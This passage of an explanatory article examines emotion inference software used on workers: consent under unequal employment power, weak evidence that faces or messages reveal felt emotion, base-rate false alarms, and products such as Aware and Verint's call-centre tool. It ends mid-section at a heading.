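# Emotion inference on workers and the limits of consent in employment

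## What emotion inference at work is and why consent is disputed

Emotion inference is the use of software to assign an emotional state to a person from observable signals such as the face, voice, written words or pulse. Vendors and researchers also call it emotion AI, affect recognition or emotion recognition. It grew out of affective computing, a field that Rosalind Picard founded in the 1990s. An article from the University of Michigan School of Information lists anger, stress, distraction and excitement among the states it is meant to detect. Employers already use it on call-centre staff, and inventors have proposed it for job interviews, office email and lorry driving. Whether it measures emotion at all is disputed.

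Employers were interested in workers' feelings long before emotion inference software existed. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) traces this interest to the 1920s, when firms used interviews and surveys to draw out sentiments that workers kept to themselves. Personality tests were common by the 1960s, and lie detectors were widespread by the late 1970s. In 1988 the US Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors, a rare case of American law restricting one of these methods. Workers had to sit down for a lie detector test, but emotion inference can run all day on recordings the employer already makes, so a worker may never get a chance to refuse.

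### From a signal to a decision

In a call centre, emotion inference can start with the employer's recording of an agent's call. EPIC, a US privacy advocacy group, described the next steps in comments to the Dutch data protection authority. Software extracts features, which are measurable parts of the signal, such as pitch, loudness, speed and pauses in a voice, or eyebrow position and mouth opening in a face. A classifier, a statistical model that sorts things into categories, then compares these features with many earlier examples that people have labelled with emotions. The closest match supplies the label, such as "angry", and often a score, such as five out of ten.

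The label then goes to a manager. The California Legislature's analysis of AB 1883, the bill that became the state's 2026 ban, describes a tool from Verint, formerly Cogito, that monitored call-centre workers for the insurers MetLife and Humana. It checked that workers kept a happy and receptive tone with customers, and it sent supervisors a report ranking them by how many suggestions for improvement they had received.

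Patent applications show most clearly what an employer might do with such a ranking, because inventors have to explain what their system is good for. For *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, Boyd and Andalibi (2023) read 86 US applications, filed between 1998 and 2020, for systems that would infer the emotions of workers or job candidates. One applicant proposed to detect tiredness, stress, anger and disrespect, and suggested that employers use the results for "laying-off underperforming employees" and for promoting those with a positive attitude to customers. Another application describes a system that records which agents have shown which skills and routes calls accordingly. Boyd and Andalibi point out that an agent who copes well with angry callers would then get more of them, in an occupation where burnout is already a problem. This could happen without anyone making a decision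 against the agent, who may never learn why the calls got worse.

A classifier produces a probability, but only five of the 86 applications listed the probability of the estimate among their outputs. Two detected only anger, so they could add to a worker's record of failings but not of successes. Forty-one gave no information about their training data, the labelled examples from which a classifier learns, so a manager who sees "angry" on the screen has no way to find out whose idea of anger the label reflects.

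### Felt, shown and perceived emotion

An August 2026 column in The Irish Times describes a past plan by the office-rental company WeWork to track people's moods with cameras in its buildings. The company had built a prototype that gave a high happiness score even to an uncomfortable smile. The prototype did not distinguish between feeling an emotion, showing it and being perceived to have it. Feeling an emotion happens within the person. Showing it is behaviour, which the person partly controls. Being perceived to have it is a judgement that somebody else makes from that behaviour, and the judgement can be wrong.

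Many jobs require workers to show feelings they may not have. Sociologists call managing one's displayed feelings for an employer emotional labour. They distinguish surface acting, in which workers change only their expression, from deep acting, in which they also try to change what they feel. Flight attendants, nurses and sales staff do both. A tool that scores a telephone agent's warmth may therefore measure how well the agent performs warmth. An employer could have reasons to care about that performance, but the tool presents the score as a fact about the agent's state of mind.

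What an emotion inference system predicts depends on its ground truth, the labels against which developers score it. If workers report their own feelings, the system learns to predict something close to felt emotion. If other people watch or listen to recordings and choose a label, it learns to predict what such observers would say. Boyd and Andalibi point out that a system that matched observers' labels perfectly would reproduce human perception, including its mistakes. Few of the applications they read identify who did the labelling. Nine mention unspecified human annotators, and seven rely on users of the system, who are sometimes the workers themselves and sometimes others, such as interviewers. One application gives separate probabilities for "expressed" and "experienced" emotion, on the ground that a person may express extreme sadness as anger. Most of the others treat outward expression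 as a direct measure of inner state, and some are meant to reveal states that the worker is trying to conceal.

The distinction matters for consent as well as accuracy. A worker who agrees to have calls recorded has agreed to share what a listener could tell from their voice, but has not necessarily agreed to a permanent record of the emotions the employer's software infers.

### Face, voice, text and body

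Of Boyd and Andalibi's 86 applications, about 40 use text, 37 use speech, 25 use facial images and about 25 use other bodily measurements, such as heart rate or skin temperature. More than half combine several kinds of data.

Imentiv AI, a Californian start-up, offers to read job candidates' emotions from their facial expressions and tone of voice, according to the *Irish Times* column. Microsoft has filed a patent on recording expressions and body language in meetings. Verint's call-centre tool infers emotion from the voice, and Amazon and Nvidia have filed patents on inferring it from audio.

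Text is the easiest signal to collect, because office workers produce it all day. Sentiment analysis, software that labels words as positive, negative or expressing a given emotion, can run over email, chat and transcribed calls. One application in Boyd and Andalibi's set covers a program that suggests changes of tone in work emails. By October 2026, the trade publication Human Resources Director was telling personnel managers that AI can now read emotion and intent in workplace chat (*Employee monitoring vs listening*, 2026).

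Bodily signals include pulse, skin conductance, posture and eye movement. One applicant proposes to estimate the concentration of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, from images of the face, and claims that this will reveal the "more than 90%" of emotions that people feel but do not show. Boyd and Andalibi object that the application does not establish that a camera can measure haemoglobin reliably in different settings, or that haemoglobin indicates a mental state.

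The four kinds overlap. Meta has patented a wearable device that would analyse its wearer's emotions from recordings of their voice and surroundings. Another applicant lists speech, posture and computer use as inputs, and adds purchase history, family information, criminal record and the weather as further possibilities. The boundaries matter more in law. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, which includes face, voice and pulse but not the meaning of written words.

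Some tools that sound similar do not infer emotion. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes Patty, an AI assistant that Burger King is putting into its cashiers' headsets, which tracks whether they say please and thank you. Patty checks for words without inferring feelings, although it monitors the same courtesy that emotional labour requires.

### How common the tools are

Nobody has a reliable count of how many employers use emotion inference. A figure of 50% circulates, but it began as a forecast. In 2023, Roemmich and colleagues cited an industry estimate that half of US employers would be using emotion AI to monitor mental wellbeing by 2024. A 2024 article from the University of Michigan School of Information then stated as fact that more than half of large US employers use it. The numbers are close enough to suggest that the forecast was mistaken for a finding, though that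 is a guess. Market forecasts and patents are not evidence of use, because they show only what analysts expect firms to buy and what inventors hope to sell.

The best recent surveys cover monitoring in general. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on answers from over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. It counts any software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, including shift scheduling, and finds at least one such tool in 90% of firms in the United States, 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain combined, and 40% in Japan. One of the 15 uses it lists, monitoring the "content or tone" of conversations, calls or emails, is close to emotion inference. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a statement from TUAC, the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD, reports that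 55% of firms in the United States, 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan monitor conversations and communications. Even the American figure is weak evidence about the use of emotion tools, since it would also count employers who search email for leaked documents or check that agents follow a script.

*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports a telephone survey of 70,316 workers across all 27 EU member states in late 2024 and early 2025. In the survey, 37% of workers said that their employer digitally monitors their working hours, 14% that it monitors their activities through cameras, and 12% that it monitors their calls or emails. The questionnaire has no question on emotion. In the four European countries that the OECD also covered, 11% or 12% of workers reported monitoring of calls or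 emails, about twice the share of firms in TUAC's figure. The European question also covers monitoring that ignores content and tone, which may explain the difference.

These answers cover only the monitoring that workers know about. Roughly half of the workers who knew they were monitored said their employer had explicitly informed them.

### What consent requires

Ethicists and lawyers commonly set four conditions for valid consent, an idea most familiar from medicine. The person must have the relevant information, have the capacity to understand it and decide, decide voluntarily, and be able to withdraw later. A signature is evidence that these conditions hold, but people can sign when they don't.

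Working adults usually have the capacity to consent, but whether they are informed is a more serious problem. Roemmich and colleagues interviewed both workers who knew of emotion AI in their workplace and workers who did not, because an employer can feed existing data into such software without telling anyone. *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) describes a report by Californian labour and research organisations on employers who collect data on workers, often without their knowledge or consent. The report draws on the accounts of 25 workers, so it documents the practice but does not show how common it is. Benjamin Granger of Qualtrics, a company that sells employee-survey software, told *Human Resources Director* that secrecy turns listening into monitoring. Openness would meet the condition that consent be informed but would not affect the other conditions.

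Consent is disputed mainly because employers have much more power than individual workers, so a worker's agreement may not be voluntary. An employer can respond to a refusal with worse shifts, a missed promotion or dismissal, while a single worker can do very little to an employer who insists. Roemmich and colleagues argue that weak worker power in the United States may leave workers unable to consent meaningfully, or to protest, even when they know about the monitoring. Boyd and Andalibi similarly argue that notifying workers does not mean they can opt out without consequences. The problem is worse for job applicants, who may lose the chance at the job if they decline the software. Of the 86 patent applications that Boyd and Andalibi read, 11 were meant for job interviews.

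A reasonable argument for letting workers consent is that people accept unwelcome conditions for pay all the time, including night shifts and uniforms, and that a rule that employees can never agree to something treats competent adults as if they could not judge their own interests. This argument works best for workers with other offers and for terms they can understand in advance. It is weaker where workers cannot know what the software will conclude or who will act on it. Jeffrey Stanton, a professor of information studies at Syracuse University, thinks that people are edging towards consent to emotion tracking because remote work in the pandemic accustomed them to monitoring. Agreement out of habit may involve no threat, but it is poor evidence that workers weighed the matter.

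Consent is hard to withdraw in practice. A call-centre agent whose employer records every call cannot easily opt out of the analysis without giving up phone work, and withdrawing consent does not erase scores that have already shaped an appraisal or a shift pattern.

Consent is one of six legal bases for processing personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and the legitimate interests of the organisation or a third party where the person's own interests do not override them. Because regulators doubt that employees can usually refuse freely, employers often have to rely on another basis.

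### Three routes to legitimacy, and a ban

Individual consent is the first way emotion inference might become legitimate, but it leaves each worker to face the employer's greater power alone. Collective agreement moves the decision to a trade union or a works council, a body that employees elect to represent them to management. Workers acting together can put pressure on an employer that one worker cannot, although the agreement also binds those who would have refused. Consultation gives workers much less power than collective agreement. According to TUAC, 63% of firms in the OECD survey claim to consult workers, but they mainly consult managers.

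Under statutory permission, the legislature, rather than employers or workers, decides the purposes for which employers may use the tools and sets the conditions. This permission can be an exception to a ban, as in the EU, which prohibits inferring emotions at work except for medical and safety uses.

The EU and California have now adopted bans that apply even when workers consent. Such bans treat emotion inference as something workers should not have to bargain over. Defenders may argue that the inferences are too unreliable to act on, or that an employer has no business with a worker's feelings even when the inferences are right. More accurate software would resolve the first objection but strengthen the second.

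## Reading emotion from faces: the 2019 review and its critics

Psychologists have spent almost a century studying how people show six emotions in their faces: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Developers of software that infers emotion from video rely on this research, because their products work only if a face shows what a person feels. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for that assumption. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the five researchers spent two years on more than 1,000 studies and were unsure at the start whether they could agree. They jointly concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for anyone to tell from a scowl alone that a person is angry.

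### The view under test

The American psychologist Paul Ekman made the six emotions famous. In his account, called the basic emotion approach, each emotion has a typical facial expression that people everywhere share because it evolved. Ekman and Wallace Friesen also devised the Facial Action Coding System, or FACS, in which trained coders record facial movements as numbered "action units". Unit 4 is a lowered brow, for example, and the predicted face for anger combines units 4, 5, 7 and 23. The codes describe only facial movements, so coders can apply them without judging what the person feels.

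Supporters of this approach expect some variation around the typical expression of an emotion, such as a scowl for anger. They attribute larger departures, like an angry person's smile, to separate causes such as social rules about what people may show. Their opponents think that variation is part of emotion itself, so that what angry people do with their faces depends on where they are, who is watching and what they want to achieve.

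Barrett and colleagues set out to test what they call the common view, not Ekman's theory. The common view is the simpler belief that each emotion has its own distinctive facial configuration, so an observer can read the emotion from the face. Companies were selling products based on that belief. Microsoft said its Emotion API, a face-classification service, could detect anger, contempt, fear and other states that the company described as universally communicated through particular expressions.

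Before the 2019 review, Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at Berkeley, had co-written a reply to a newspaper article by Barrett, objecting that she had misdescribed Darwin's claims and that the dispute belonged in scientific journals. Since the review appeared in a journal and dealt with the common view, a follower of Ekman can accept most of its findings. But they would have to give up the idea that matters to an employer, which is that the typical expression is a reliable sign of the emotion.

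### Four criteria

A manager or program that infers happiness from a smile is making a reverse inference. This inference depends on p(happiness | smile), the probability that a smiling person is happy. Experiments on how people express emotion mostly measure p(smile | happiness), the share of happy people who smile. The two probabilities can be very different. For example, even if every angry person scowled, most of the scowls in an office might come from people reading small print.

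Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for soundly inferring an emotion from a face. Reliability means that people who feel the emotion make the expected face more often than chance would predict. Specificity means that people seldom make that face when they do not feel the emotion. Generalisability requires both patterns to hold across studies, situations and populations. Validity requires independent evidence that the person felt the emotion. For reliability and specificity, Barrett and colleagues adopted thresholds from earlier research, counting a rate of 70% to 90% as strong evidence for the common view, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. The EU's legislators later cited shortcomings in reliability, specificity and generalisability among their reasons for banning emotion recognition at work.

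Validity is the hardest condition to meet, because nobody has an instrument that detects anger independently of human judgement. Blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry, and it also rises in other states. The patterns of brain activity that distinguish emotions in one study do not reappear in the next. Researchers therefore rely on participants' reports, observers' judgements, or their own assumption that a film clip makes people sad. Barrett and colleagues argue that such experiments measure agreement between judges, which scientists wrongly call accuracy.

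Self-report also has weaknesses. Some people cannot put their feelings into words, and some are unaware of them. A worker may also have reasons not to be fully candid with an employer. Still, self-report is the only one of these measures in which the person who has the feeling describes it.

### How often people scowl when angry

Barrett told the Association for Psychological Science that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. In another interview she put it at less than 30%. The review draws on a meta-analysis that pooled 47 studies with 3,599 participants, and its results are consistent with her estimate. The researchers in these studies exposed people to something they expected to provoke an emotion and recorded their facial expressions. The predicted expression appeared in 19% of emotional episodes on average, and in 15% to 25% for individual emotions, which is weak evidence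 at best by the review's thresholds.

Studies of everyday life give similar results. One team filmed families at home over four days. During conflicts, such as bickering between siblings or arguments about homework, the children scowled 16.2% of the time and raised their voices 42% of the time. Another team studied judo fighters who had just won a match, looking for the "Duchenne" smile, which lifts the cheeks as well as the lips and which many psychologists regard as a sign of real happiness. Only eight of 55 winners produced it, all while interacting with someone. In a second group, 25 of 119 did. Facing an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

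Specificity matters more to an employer, but there is much less evidence on it because most studies do not report how often people make the expected face when they do not feel the emotion. The few examples are discouraging. In one experiment, researchers restrained one-year-olds' arms to make them angry. The infants made the predicted anger face 24% of the time, while 54% of them made the face for surprise and 25% the face for joy. These results may not carry over to adult workers, but adults also scowl for reasons other than anger. Barrett mentions concentration, which office work requires for much of the day.

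### Small-scale societies

If the six expressions evolved, people with little exposure to Western culture should share them. Ekman tested this from the late 1960s among the Fore of Papua New Guinea and other groups. In one experiment, the researchers read short stories to Fore participants and asked them to show how their faces would look if they were the person in the story. American students then watched videotapes of nine of the participants and chose from six emotion words. The students picked the intended word 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust, but only 27% for surprise and 18% for fear. Guessing would give about 17%.

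In other early experiments, participants from remote societies showed high agreement when they matched photographs of posed faces to emotion words or stories. These results became the main support for the claim that people everywhere recognise the six expressions. Until 2008, that claim rested largely on three papers.

Later researchers used more varied methods and found less agreement. Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania heard a story about an emotion and chose the photograph of a face that matched it. They did better than chance when choosing between a pleasant and an unpleasant face, so they may have been recognizing pleasantness rather than a particular emotion. Of the 27 Hadza who had minimal contact with other cultures, only 12 reliably matched the wide-eyed, gasping face to the story about fear. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpreted the same face as a threat of attack.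 When the Hadza described faces in their own words, they called the scowling face angry 65% of the time, but they often used "anger" for frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkling faces too.

Much of the difference between the early and the later results comes from how the experimenters asked participants to name the emotion. A participant who has to pick one of six words cannot answer "puzzled", and can sometimes find the expected answer by eliminating the others. In another experiment, participants judged a person with a scowling face to be determined or puzzled, depending on the story they heard with it. Labelled collections of faces raise the same problem for software, because annotators who choose from a short list will appear to agree more than they would if they used their own words.

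The evidence from remote societies still leaves a gap in both sides' arguments, because nearly all of it concerns how people judge faces. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured how people in these societies move their faces while having an emotion.

### A dispute over size

Two years after the review, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) published a further meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* The average co-occurrence of an emotion and its full predicted expression was .13, on a scale where 1 would mean that they always occurred together. Counting partial expressions as well, such as a lowered brow without tightened lips, raised the figure to .23. The correlation between how intensely people reported feeling an emotion and the intensity of the predicted expression was .30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably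 co-occur with their predicted facial signals.

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published comment on their article, accepts the figures but draws the opposite conclusion. It points out that the association is as much as one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and that 76% of the pooled results in social and personality research are weaker.

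The two sides judge the same number by different standards. A correlation of .30 is respectable evidence that feelings affect faces, which matters for a theory of emotion. But it also means that expression accounts for about 9% of the variation in how strongly people say they feel. Psychologists can work with a link of that strength by averaging over hundreds of participants, but a supervisor can't do that with one agent's score for one afternoon.

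### Observers' labels and people's own reports

Cowen and Keltner (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, tested universality with machine learning and found much more regularity. Their team, which included Google researchers, collected human ratings of 186,744 videos and trained a neural network to assign the same labels, such as awe, confusion and anger (Scientific American, *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*). They then ran the network on six million public videos from 144 countries. Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021) describes this as the first worldwide analysis of how people use facial expressions in everyday life. The network detected similar expressions in similar situations, such as weddings and sporting competitions, across 12 world regions. Yasmin Anwar of UC Berkeley reports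 that people from different cultures share about 70% of the expressions they use in such situations.

This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary local customs. We can learn little from it about feelings, because nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. The study used raters' labels as ground truth, so a bored wedding guest who smiled politely counted the same as a happy one.

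Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, asked 5,833 participants in six countries to imitate the faces in 4,659 photographs and to rate each expression for 48 emotions and mental states. The people making the expressions supplied the labels, but because they were copying photographs, their ratings record what they thought each face conveyed. A network that predicts those ratings has therefore learned the meanings people give to expressions.

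A third large project did collect self-reports. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) recorded 45,231 webcam reactions to 2,185 short videos of events such as births, accidents and practical jokes, and asked participants which of 34 emotions they had felt. The researchers then tried to predict the feelings from the faces. The predictions were good for the average feeling a video evoked, with a correlation of .70 in the United States and .80 in Japan, but only modestly accurate for a single person's reaction. One individual's response captured 14.5% of the variance in average expression in the United States and 3.1% in Japan.

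So a camera could help to establish that a film clip tends to amuse people, if enough people watch it. That is useful to a film studio, but an employer who scores individual workers needs predictions about individuals, and those were weak. Several of the researchers work at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-reading software, so they had no obvious motive to play down what faces reveal. Conditions were also favourable, because the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively after people in a pilot said they had suppressed their reactions. Workers who perform emotional labour are told to suppress their reactions for much of the day, so a tool would probably do worse on them.

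### Why a high benchmark score says little about feelings

If annotators have marked every posed scowl in a collection of photographs as "anger", software that returns "anger" for every scowl will score close to 100%, even if none of the people photographed were angry. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) note in *The emotion–facial expression link* that the makers of several automatic tools assumed that facial expressions match feelings, although researchers still dispute this.

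To infer emotion from video, software first has to detect a facial movement, and then somebody has to justify inferring a feeling from that movement. Barrett and colleagues report that programs detected action units with over 90% accuracy in frontal, well-lit, posed photographs. In a 2017 contest on less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83%. Vision models have improved greatly since then, and there is no reason to doubt that they can now detect a lowered brow in poor light. But even perfect detection of scowls would not reliably identify anger, because people scowl in about a quarter of their angry moments and also scowl when they are not angry, such as while working on a spreadsheet.

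Recent experiments show how much emotion recognition depends on where the label comes from. In *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR*, Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise emotions in people wearing virtual-reality headsets, which hide the eyes and brows. They showed 20 volunteers photographs of faces expressing six emotions or a neutral state, and asked them to try to feel each emotion and then express it. The label was the emotion the volunteers were told to express, rather than a self-report or an observer's judgement. The best system scored 51% on macro-F1, a measure that averages over the seven categories and penalises both misses and false alarms. OpenFace 3.0, an existing face-analysis program, reached about 16% accuracy with the upper face covered, against about 14% for guessing. The exact scores are fragile because the test set contained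 only two people, but the volunteers were doing their best to display a named emotion in front of laboratory cameras.

Some systems attach a confidence score to each label, but a model can give "angry" a high score for an expression over which human judges would split, so it is a mistake for a manager to take a high score as reassurance. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, explains why. Annotators often disagree about the same face. Adding annotators removes some of the uncertainty, but some remains however many there are, because people see different things in the face. With the few annotators that developers can afford, nobody can estimate this remaining uncertainty well for a single face.

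Inoshita then argues that the person who has the emotion should have the final say about what it means. This requires a further premise, which Inoshita states, that nobody should treat a system as the authority on something it cannot recover. An employer could reject that premise but would still have to accept the statistics. Inoshita also defines meaning by annotators' judgements, so the argument concerns how well software can infer what observers would think. The gap between observers' opinions and the worker's feelings is an additional problem.

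### Culture and disability

*Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions* summarises research finding that people recognise expressions more accurately in members of their own cultural group. If annotators in one country label the faces used to train the software and an employer uses it on staff in another, the software will repeat the annotators' misreadings.

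Cowen and colleagues found that many facial movements accompanied similar feelings in Japan and the Western countries they studied but differed in intensity. A tool that learned intensity from American faces would therefore misjudge how strongly Japanese workers feel. The Japanese sample had only 61 people, although each watched about 274 videos on average.

The spontaneous expressions of people blind from birth resemble those of sighted people, in that neither group reliably makes the predicted faces. But when researchers ask them to show a particular emotion, blind participants produce the conventional expression less consistently than sighted ones. They also move their heads and eyes in unusual ways, for example to hear echoes better, which reveals their blindness to human raters and can bias the ratings. A job candidate who has to look enthusiastic for a camera is in much the same position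 as a participant posing on request, so a blind candidate could lose marks despite being just as enthusiastic.

These findings concern people and the human judges who rate them. They give good reason to expect unequal errors from software, but measuring those errors would require testing each product on the workers it will be used on.

### A tool that is right 80% of the time

Even a tool that worked far better than the evidence on faces suggests would produce mostly false alarms if the state it looked for was uncommon. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of an employer's 1,000 staff are in distress, and that the tool flags 80% of them and clears 80% of the others. It would flag 40 workers who are in distress and 190 who are not.

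| | In distress | Not in distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The tool flags 230 people, of whom 40, or about 17%, are in distress. The other 190 are flagged wrongly. Wrong flags outnumber correct ones because the tool flags 20% of the 950 people who are not in distress and 80% of the 50 who are. For half of the flags to be correct while the tool still catches 40 of the 50, it would have to clear about 96% of the workers who are not in distress.

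Overall accuracy does not show this. A tool that never flagged anyone would be useless, but it would be right about 95% of the staff and therefore more accurate than this one.

A flagged worker is more than three times as likely to be in distress as a colleague picked at random. If the only consequence is an offer of a confidential conversation that anyone can decline, 190 unnecessary offers may be acceptable. But if the flag goes into an appraisal, the employer marks down 190 people for distress they do not have and misses ten people who are in distress.

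Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse. If the tool checked everyone ten times and its errors were independent, about 850 of the 950 workers who were not in distress would receive at least one false flag. In practice the errors would not be independent, because the tool would repeatedly flag a person whose resting face looks unhappy. A manager would see the repeated flags as confirmation.

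### Whether context and several signals repair the problem

Defenders of emotion inference can reply that a good system would consider the voice, words, pulse and situation as well as the face. Barrett's own work supports part of this reply. In a later study using photographs of professional actors, Barrett's group found that the same facial configuration can express anger, happiness or another emotion depending on the context, and that human observers use context to work out which, as Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* reports. According to the 2019 review, facial movements might also become diagnostic of emotion if researchers measured them along with enough context.

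The employer could add a voice tool that is also right 80% of the time and flag only the workers whom both tools pick out. If the tools err independently, they flag 32 of the 50 distressed workers and 38 of the 950 others. The share of flags that are correct rises from 17% to 46%, but the employer misses 18 distressed workers instead of ten. If the two tools make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. Shared mistakes are likely in the workplace, because an agent who puts on a cheerful manner for customers does so with both face and voice, and a naturally flat speaker may also have a still face.

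Combining signals has produced moderate gains in experiments. In Nierula and colleagues' study, video of the lower face alone scored 41% and electrical signals from the facial muscles alone scored 43%, against 51% for both together. The muscle signals came from sensors pressed against the skin, which few employers could ask staff to wear. Pulse and skin conductance are easier to collect, but the review found no pattern in such measurements that consistently identifies a particular emotion across studies.

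Using context raises a different difficulty. If a system has a record that an agent has just taken a complaint, it can predict that the agent is annoyed, and will often be right, because most people would be. But the prediction is based on the situation, so the system would make the same one for an agent who did not mind. Cowen and colleagues' results suggest the same problem, since predictions were good for the typical reaction to a video but much weaker for a particular viewer's.

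Barrett and colleagues recommend learning what a particular person's expressions mean by recording that person across many situations and times of day. They would combine video with measurements of heart activity, gaze and brain activity, and a record of who else is present. They also suggest inviting people to rate how they felt in the recordings. This is attractive as research with volunteers, but an employer who adopted it would have to collect far more about each worker than a camera provides, and would still depend on workers to say how they feel.

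## Reading emotion from office messages

Most office messages do not state how the writer feels, so software that scores all of them has to infer emotion from the wording. Messages look like a better source than faces to an employer who wants to know how staff feel, because workers sometimes state feelings that a camera could not establish, as when someone types "I'm exhausted" into a chat.

One widely sold product of this kind is Aware, made by an American start-up of the same name. HR Grapevine's *‘Chilling’ surveillance* (February 2024), relaying a CNBC report, named Starbucks, Walmart, AstraZeneca, Delta Air Lines, T-Mobile and Nestlé among the companies using it on employees' messages. Fast Company Middle East adds Chevron. Aware also searches for leaked passwords, card numbers and source code, so a company on the list may have bought it for security and never used it to score employees'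 moods.

Mimecast, an email-security company, bought the start-up Aware in August 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mimecast acquires Aware to enhance security and compliance in workplace collaboration tools* (2024). In Mimecast's announcement, Aware's chief executive, Jeff Schumann, called humans "the new endpoints and the greatest risk to any business". An endpoint is a device through which an attacker can enter a network. The tool, which its makers had advertised as a way to listen to employees, became part of a system for managing the risk employees pose.

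### What Aware infers, and about whom

Aware's *Spotlight*, an undated brochure for the reporting part of the product, offers employers an "authentic reflection of how colleagues feel", updated daily. Mimecast's *Aware* manual describes an indicator that measures the "overall attitude, mood, feeling, and emotion" of conversations. The output is much simpler. An Aware help page, which survives as a copy on a test site, lists five labels for a message, from "very negative" to "very positive", and defines a negative message as one whose emotion "is perceived to be angry or upsetting". This definition concerns the reader's impression of a message rather than the sender's feelings, which the brochure promises to reflect.

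A separate model scores toxicity. The brochure distinguishes a message calling a company initiative poor, which is negative but acceptable, from one that uses an obscenity and demands that somebody be fired.

Aware reports results both for groups and for named people, in different parts of the product. Spotlight shows averages for the company, a topic or a group, including private groups. Carahsoft's *Mimecast Solutions for the Public Sector* describes Spotlight's reports as aggregated and anonymised. Employers use Search & Discover for investigations. According to a datasheet from Mimecast (2024), they can filter messages by user, by group and by positive, negative or neutral sentiment, and can see edited or deleted messages. An HR investigator can therefore pull up one worker's negative messages. Mimecast's *Governance & Compliance* manual describes the same search, with sentiment analysis,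 for email.

Since April 2026, customers have been able to stop administrators from seeing message text, according to Mimecast's *Aware* (2026) service notice. This protection is useful, but each employer decides whether to switch it on.

Workers would also struggle to learn which messages the software covers. Mimecast's *Slack Sentiment Analysis*, an article for prospective customers, states that Aware bases its sentiment analysis on public channels. The manual also includes private groups, and the brochure lists direct messages among the sources analysed. Differences between versions or customers' settings may explain this, but an employee who relied on the article could be badly wrong about which messages are analysed at their own workplace.

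Other vendors offer parts of the same service. Workleap (2026) launched an AI agent in Slack in February 2026 that gives managers real-time information on engagement and performance. Workvivo advertises AI that turns chat threads into ranked themes and sentiment scores. In *Predictive AI Identifies At-Risk Employees, Empowering Managers with Proactive Strategies*, Teamflect offers to identify individual employees with burnout or declining sentiment. In an undated post, *AI Will Rewrite Employee Experience, And Deep Listening Shows How*, an analyst at the research firm Forrester claims that current models can tell burnout from ordinary stress in Teams chats, and estimates that vendors are one to two years from selling a complete product.

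### How a classifier learns to label a message

To build a text classifier, developers collect messages and have annotators label each one, for example as positive, neutral or negative. The model turns a message into numbers and calculates a probability for each label. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model after each batch of messages so that it gives a higher probability to the labels the annotators chose. The developers then test the model on labelled messages kept out of training and count how often its label matches the annotators' label.

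Suppose three annotators read "Fine, I'll do it," and two label it negative and one neutral. If the developers keep only the majority label, the model learns that the message is negative but nothing about the disagreement. As with faces, the labels record what observers think, and nobody has asked the sender, who may have been happy to do it.

According to Mimecast's article, Aware's data scientists found that people disagree about the sentiment of a message about 15% of the time. Mimecast claims that its models routinely perform close to the human benchmark. If so, the software gives roughly the answer another reader would give, which may not be what the sender felt.

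Readers agree less when they have to judge more than whether a message is pleasant. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) used recorded two-person dialogues that evaluators had rated turn by turn for pleasantness, arousal and dominance (how much in control the speaker seems). On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their ratings of the same turn agreed at 0.689 for pleasantness but at only 0.411 on average over the three dimensions. A small model that saw a single turn matched the ratings at 0.130, but it was much weaker than a current commercial model, so its score is poor evidence about today's products. The evaluators' disagreement is more relevant to Forrester's claim, because a tool that separates burnout from ordinary stress has to draw a finer distinction than pleasant or unpleasant.

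An employer can give a general-purpose large language model a whole thread and ask how each person feels, without needing a labelled set of office messages. Benjamin Granger of Qualtrics told Human Resources Director that such models can show how people feel about particular issues, how strong the emotion is and what they intend. They cope with slang and context far better than earlier classifiers did, but they still have only the text, so at best they offer a very good reader's opinion. Inoshita cites experiments in which language models reproduced the emotion labels that people gave but not the uncertainty in those labels, so a confident answer based on messages is no more reassuring than one based on faces.

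To test whether a model tracks what workers feel, researchers would have to ask them how they felt soon after they sent messages, keep the answers from the employer, and compare each person's answers with the model's scores. The webcam study by Cowen and colleagues did something similar for faces, and its predictions were weak for individuals. Mimecast's 15% comes from comparing readers with one another, so it does not show how such a test would turn out.

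### Where the words mislead

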